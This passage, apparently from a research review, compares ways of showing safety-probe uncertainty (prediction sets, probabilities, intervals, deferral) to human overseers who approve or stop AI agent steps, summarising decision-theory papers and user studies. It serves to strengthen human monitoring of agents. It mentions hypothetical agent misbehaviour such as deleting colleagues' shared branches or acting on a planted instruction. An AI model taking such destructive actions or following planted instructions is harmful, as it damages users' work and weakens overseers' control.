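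The first method requires a record of how often each label was true when a given set appeared, which coverage doesn't supply. Suppose two probes each choose between "safe" and "harmful" with 95% coverage. One always gives a single label, which is wrong 5% of the time. The other lists both labels for half of the steps and gives a single label for the rest, and those single labels are wrong 10% of the time. Zwart (2026), in *Conformal Tradeoffs*, proposes fixing the thresholds first, then using fresh labelled data to count how often each set occurs with each true label. Zwart's procedure covers two-label problems and was tested on simulations and chemical data, not on people. Still, a team could show an overseer the resulting counts, such as "10 of the last 20 steps with this set were harmful".

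Her knowledge can affect her losses more than the choice of display does. Suppose 100 steps are shown with a 6% chance of harm, and she remembers asking for 80 of them. Only one of those 80 is harmful, while five of the other 20 are. If she relies on the 6% figure and stops all 100, she loses 94. If she approves the 80 she asked for and stops the rest, she loses 35. Hullman and colleagues conclude that the ideal signal here is a probability calibrated on both her judgement and the model's prediction. A team could estimate that probability only if it recorded her judgement before she saw the readout.

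Hullman and colleagues see some value in prediction sets. When there are a thousand possible labels, a short list saves people the effort of considering them all, and seeing alternatives may make them think more broadly. With only three risk levels, a set saves hardly any effort. The researchers also suggest reversing the usual design process by first setting a minimum level of usefulness and then maximizing coverage without falling below it.

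A display can also do the cost calculation for the user. *From Confidence Scores to Decision Consequences* (Bench, 2026) converts calibrated probabilities into expected costs for a model that detects an irregular heartbeat from a wearable sensor. The threshold for a positive result falls from 38% to 22% as the assumed yearly stroke risk after a missed case rises from 2.5% to 5.5%. When the two kinds of error had very different costs, discarding the predictions with the highest expected cost generally worked better than discarding the least confident ones. But adding noise to the sensor data made the probabilities less reliable, and the benefit varied with the amount of noise. For the call with a 6% chance of harm, such a display would show an expected cost of 1.2 for approving and 0.94 for stopping. Bench did not test whether people understand expected costs better than probabilities.

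### The case for sets when people want a guarantee

Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues argue in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (2025) that calibrated probabilities suit people who want the lowest expected loss, while prediction sets suit people who want a guarantee. Someone who wants a guarantee picks a level, say 90%, and works out for each action the loss she can be 90% sure of not exceeding. She then takes the action with the lowest such loss. People in finance call this criterion value at risk.

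The paper proves that if the decision maker knows only the set and its coverage, her best policy is to choose the action whose worst outcome among the labels in the set is least bad. It also proves that she does as well with the sets as with the full probabilities if the designer builds the sets around how bad each outcome would be for her, because her goal doesn't depend on the information they leave out.

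To build one of these sets, the designer first finds the best action and a guaranteed limit on its loss, then includes every label for which that action's loss stays within the limit. The set is therefore not simply a list of the most probable labels. Because the method already produces a recommended action, the display could show only that action to an overseer whose goal matches the one Kiyani and colleagues assume.

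This decision maker can take large risks, although Kiyani and colleagues call her risk-averse. Approving the call with a 6% chance of harm causes no loss 94% of the time, so at the 90% level its guaranteed maximum loss is 0, while that of stopping is 1. She approves, and would do so even if the harm caused a loss of 20,000, because the criterion ignores how bad the worst 10% of outcomes are. At the 95% level, the guaranteed maximum loss from approving is 20, so she stops.

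Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, keep the sets but return to expected cost. They ask how high the expected cost of an action could be if the only thing she knows is that the set misses the truth with a probability of at most α. Their answer is

worst expected cost = *c*ᵢₙ + α × max(0, *c*ₒᵤₜ − *c*ᵢₙ),

where *c*ᵢₙ is the action's highest cost among labels in the set and *c*ₒᵤₜ is its highest cost among labels outside it. For {low} with α = 0.1, approving gets 0 + 0.1 × 20 = 2 and stopping gets 1, so she should stop.

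| What she knows | What she wants | Decision on the 6% call |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated probabilities | Lowest expected cost | Stop |
| The set {low} with 90% coverage | Best guarantee at the 90% level | Approve |
| The set {low} with 90% coverage | Lowest worst-case expected cost | Stop |

Under Wang and Dobriban's rule, she should also stop any step whose set includes "high", so at 90% coverage she would stop every step and the display would not help her decide. A set of {low} can justify approval only if coverage is above 95%, because α × 20 must be less than 1. The derivation assumes that the stated coverage holds in each individual case, which Wang and Dobriban acknowledge is not generally achievable in practice.

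They also tested their rule on chest X-rays with four diagnoses and four possible responses, such as antibiotics or further tests. When they multiplied the penalties for severe mistakes by ten, Kiyani and colleagues' method did much worse as the allowed miss rate rose. Their own rule stayed stable, made almost none of the worst mistakes, and had nearly as low an average penalty as acting directly on calibrated probabilities. With the original penalties, acting on the probabilities had the lowest average penalty but made severe mistakes much more often. A program made all the choices, so the tests show how good the rules are, not whether people would follow them.

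The choice between sets and probabilities depends partly on whether the overseer cares how bad the uncovered cases are. She should care if the agent can delete files or send private data, and this weighs against relying on value at risk at ordinary coverage levels. The choice also depends on whether she can trust the probabilities. New tasks can make a probability such as 6% unreliable, but they can also reduce a set's coverage, so switching to sets does not solve that problem.

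A display could also show a separate set of possible consequences for each action. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) does this because the outcome depends on the action taken, and it compares the sets using the worst-case rule. In the branch example, the set for approving might be {only unwanted branches lost, colleagues' work lost} and the set for stopping might be {a short delay}. These sets are closer to the overseer's decision than a set of risk levels. They would be difficult to calibrate, though, because a team rarely learns what a stopped command would have done.

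### Percentages, words and intervals

People can learn to correct a badly calibrated percentage with enough feedback. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people 50 one-second animations of coloured dots. After each one, people saw an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots, along with its confidence, and judged whether the answer was right. The colours were equally common, so the confidence score was the only clue. The AI was right half the time, and people got feedback after every round.

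| Version of the confidence score | Accuracy in the first 10 rounds | Accuracy in the last 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed, so that higher scores meant the AI was more often wrong | 42% | 69% |

An ideal observer would have been right 97% of the time. Of the people shown reversed scores, 44% had still not learned to use them by the later rounds, compared with under 15% in the other groups. Real probes can also give reversed scores, as Chrabąszcz and colleagues' probes for two Gemma 4 models did worse than guessing on a new dataset. An overseer would find such a reversal much harder to notice than the people shown reversed scores did, because harm is rare and she seldom learns whether she decided correctly.

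A high confidence score doesn't always persuade people either. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people answered questions with AI help. The AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether they switched to its answer, and the quality of its explanation changed how much its confidence mattered. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025), 373 people judged whether written accounts of events such as car accidents were truthful. For each account, a fictitious AI with an accuracy of either 54% or 89% gave a verdict and a confidence score. People followed the more accurate AI more closely, but they departed further from its verdicts when it was more confident, especially when it judged an account to be deceptive. These departures made the results worse or did not improve them.

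People have more room to depart from an extreme score, which might explain part of this effect, but not why it was stronger for accusations. Loconte and colleagues suggest that people assume others are honest and expect bad social consequences from calling someone a liar. An overseer might also resist a readout of "deception", although accusing a program is probably easier than accusing a person.

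Verbal labels can change decisions even when people already have a numerical forecast. In *Mixed Uncertainty in One View*, Fygenson, Padilla and Matzen (2026) ran three experiments with 923 people in total. Participants saw a wind speed forecast and decided whether to shut off an electrical circuit, since strong wind could start a fire. They earned 5 cents for each correct decision, paid 2 cents for each shut-off, and lost 10 cents if they left the circuit on and the wind became too strong, so shutting it off was the better choice when the chance of strong wind was above 35%.

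In the first experiment, some forecasts came with a note that forecasters had low confidence in them. People then shut off the circuit more often at a 25% risk and less often at 50% and 75%. Since the outcomes followed the charted risks, both changes made their choices worse. A high-confidence note changed little, except that it led to more shut-offs at a 95% risk. In the second experiment, icons had much the same effect as words. These labels described human forecasters' confidence, and people may respond differently when a language model writes that it is "fairly sure". But an overseer who sees "risk 50%, low confidence" could likewise hesitate to stop a step that she should stop.

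In the same task, people might act whenever the interval crosses the danger line. That could explain earlier research, cited by Fygenson and colleagues, in which people were more cautious with 95% intervals than with 50% intervals. The top of a symmetric 50% interval crosses the line when the risk is above 25%, and the top of a 95% interval crosses it when the risk is above 2.5%. If people follow this rule, the designer sets their threshold for action by choosing the interval. A 90% interval would be about right for an overseer who should stop when the risk is above 4.8%, because its top crosses the line at 5%.

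People can also misunderstand what an interval means. Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, tested a planning tool with 12 ward managers and 4 nurses at a hospital. The tool forecast how much care patients would need and how many staff would be absent. All 16 used a version without intervals and one with 95% intervals, in varying order, and then a third that also showed how past forecasts had turned out.

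The researchers scored answers with F1, which is 1 for a perfect answer and falls when people miss days or choose wrong ones. When finding the days that needed action, people scored an average of 0.96 without intervals and 0.94 with them. But they scored only 0.31 and 0.38 when finding the days with the most or least certain forecasts, even though the tool explained that a wider band meant more uncertainty. On the questions that people answered with all three versions, the intervals did not significantly change accuracy.

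Counts may be easier to use. Rollwagen and colleagues describe a skin-cancer screening study by Cao and colleagues in which showing uncertainty as a frequency helped people adjust their reliance on the model and reduced confirmation bias. For the 6% call, such a display would read "6 of 100 calls like this were high-risk", which at least shows the high-risk label that the set {low} leaves out.

### Changes in confidence without changes in accuracy

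In the nurse-scheduling study, average confidence was 5.00 out of 7 without intervals, 3.94 with them and 4.44 when people also saw past performance. Only the difference between the first two was statistically significant. The drop could reflect better judgement, since people with uncertain forecasts perhaps ought to be less confident, or confusion, since they often couldn't tell which forecasts were uncertain. The study found no significant link between people's confidence and how well they did.

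Other displays affect confidence in the opposite direction. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people rated their confidence in their decisions at about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI expressed high certainty and about 5.6 when it expressed low certainty. Explaining the AI's uncertainty made no measurable difference. Their confidence was only slightly lower when the AI's advice was wrong. The effects are small, but they suggest that a readout that seems more certain can make the person reading it more confident.

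Some designers ask people to commit to a judgement before they see any advice. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* had every participant do this, so the study can't show whether it helped. It does show that committing first doesn't ensure people use advice well. The researchers told participants how accurate the AI was, but even after seeing its answers, participants did much worse than the AI. The published statistics imply that only about 27 people took part.

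Whether or not asking overseers for a judgement first improves their decisions, it also gives the team a record of what they thought without the readout. The team would need that record to calibrate a probability on both the judgement and the readout. Asking takes time, so a team might do it only on a random sample of steps.

### Matching the display to the task

An overseer choosing between approving and stopping needs the chance of harm, and also a recommendation if the team knows how she weighs a wrong approval against a wrong stop. The chance of the most likely label is not enough, because she can't tell from "Low risk, 92%" whether the other 8% is mostly medium risk or high risk. If the probabilities are too unreliable to show, a warning with its past record, such as "1 in 12 of these alarms was real", may be better than a prediction set.

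Prediction sets are more promising when a reviewer is investigating why an agent acted as it did, because different causes call for different checks. If the set is {planted instruction, misread request}, she can search the tool outputs for the first and reread the user's message for the second. She also has more time than someone approving a command, and a set that omits the true cause may only delay her. But people do worse with long lists, so a team would have to keep the sets short.

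For some decisions, showing the reviewer where to look would be more useful. In a blog post about her group's photograph experiment, Jessica Hullman (2024) suggests that AI could predict which features of a case are most informative, so that people can concentrate on those. For the branches, a display could highlight the part of the command that selects the shared server, next to the user's words "clean up old branches". The reviewer could then judge what the user meant.

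In the final table, T marks results from tests with people, though none of those tests involved reading concept sets about an agent. I marks inferences from the design of a display or from related evidence, and U marks untested ideas.

| Display | What it conveys | Effect on accuracy | Effect on confidence | Main failure | Decision it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single label | The probe's best guess (I) | 81% right on emails, against 76% without help (T) | Lower trust in the model than with sets, in a test of 30 people (T) | When the label was wrong, people got only 55% of emails right (T) | Routine steps that are easy to undo (I) |
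| Label with probability | The best guess and, if calibrated, how often it is right (I) | On distorted photographs, 90% right on easy ones, against 80% with sets (T) | Slightly higher when the AI seems certain (T) | On one group of hard photographs, 17% right, against 24% without help (T) | Approving or stopping, if the label is "harmful" (I) |
| Top-k list | The likeliest labels, but not how certain the probe is (I) | Lower than with sets on three tasks (T) | Unknown (U) | Its length is the same for clear and doubtful cases (I) | Looking for possible causes after an incident (U) |
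| Prediction set | The labels that the probe can't rule out (I) | Higher than without help on three tasks (T) | Higher trust in the model than with a single label, at equal accuracy (T) | It can leave out a rare label that should change the decision (I) | Investigations in which each cause needs a different check (U) |
| Set with probabilities | The same labels and the chance of each (I) | Unknown (U) | Unknown (U) | It still hides the chance of labels outside the set (I) | Choosing which cause to check first (U) |
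| Deferral only | That a person should look at the step (I) | About 28% right on three hand-picked photographs, against 11% with misleading sets (T) | About the same as with sets for every case (T) | Steps that the probe gets confidently wrong never reach her (I) | Long runs of mostly routine steps (I) |
| No readout | Only the request and the agent's record (I) | On one group of hard photographs, 22 points higher than with a top-ten list (T) | People felt better able to predict a chatbot after a second chat (T) | With only a short description, people approved 55% of unsafe requests (T) | Steps whose facts she can check directly, or for which no one has validated the probe (I) |
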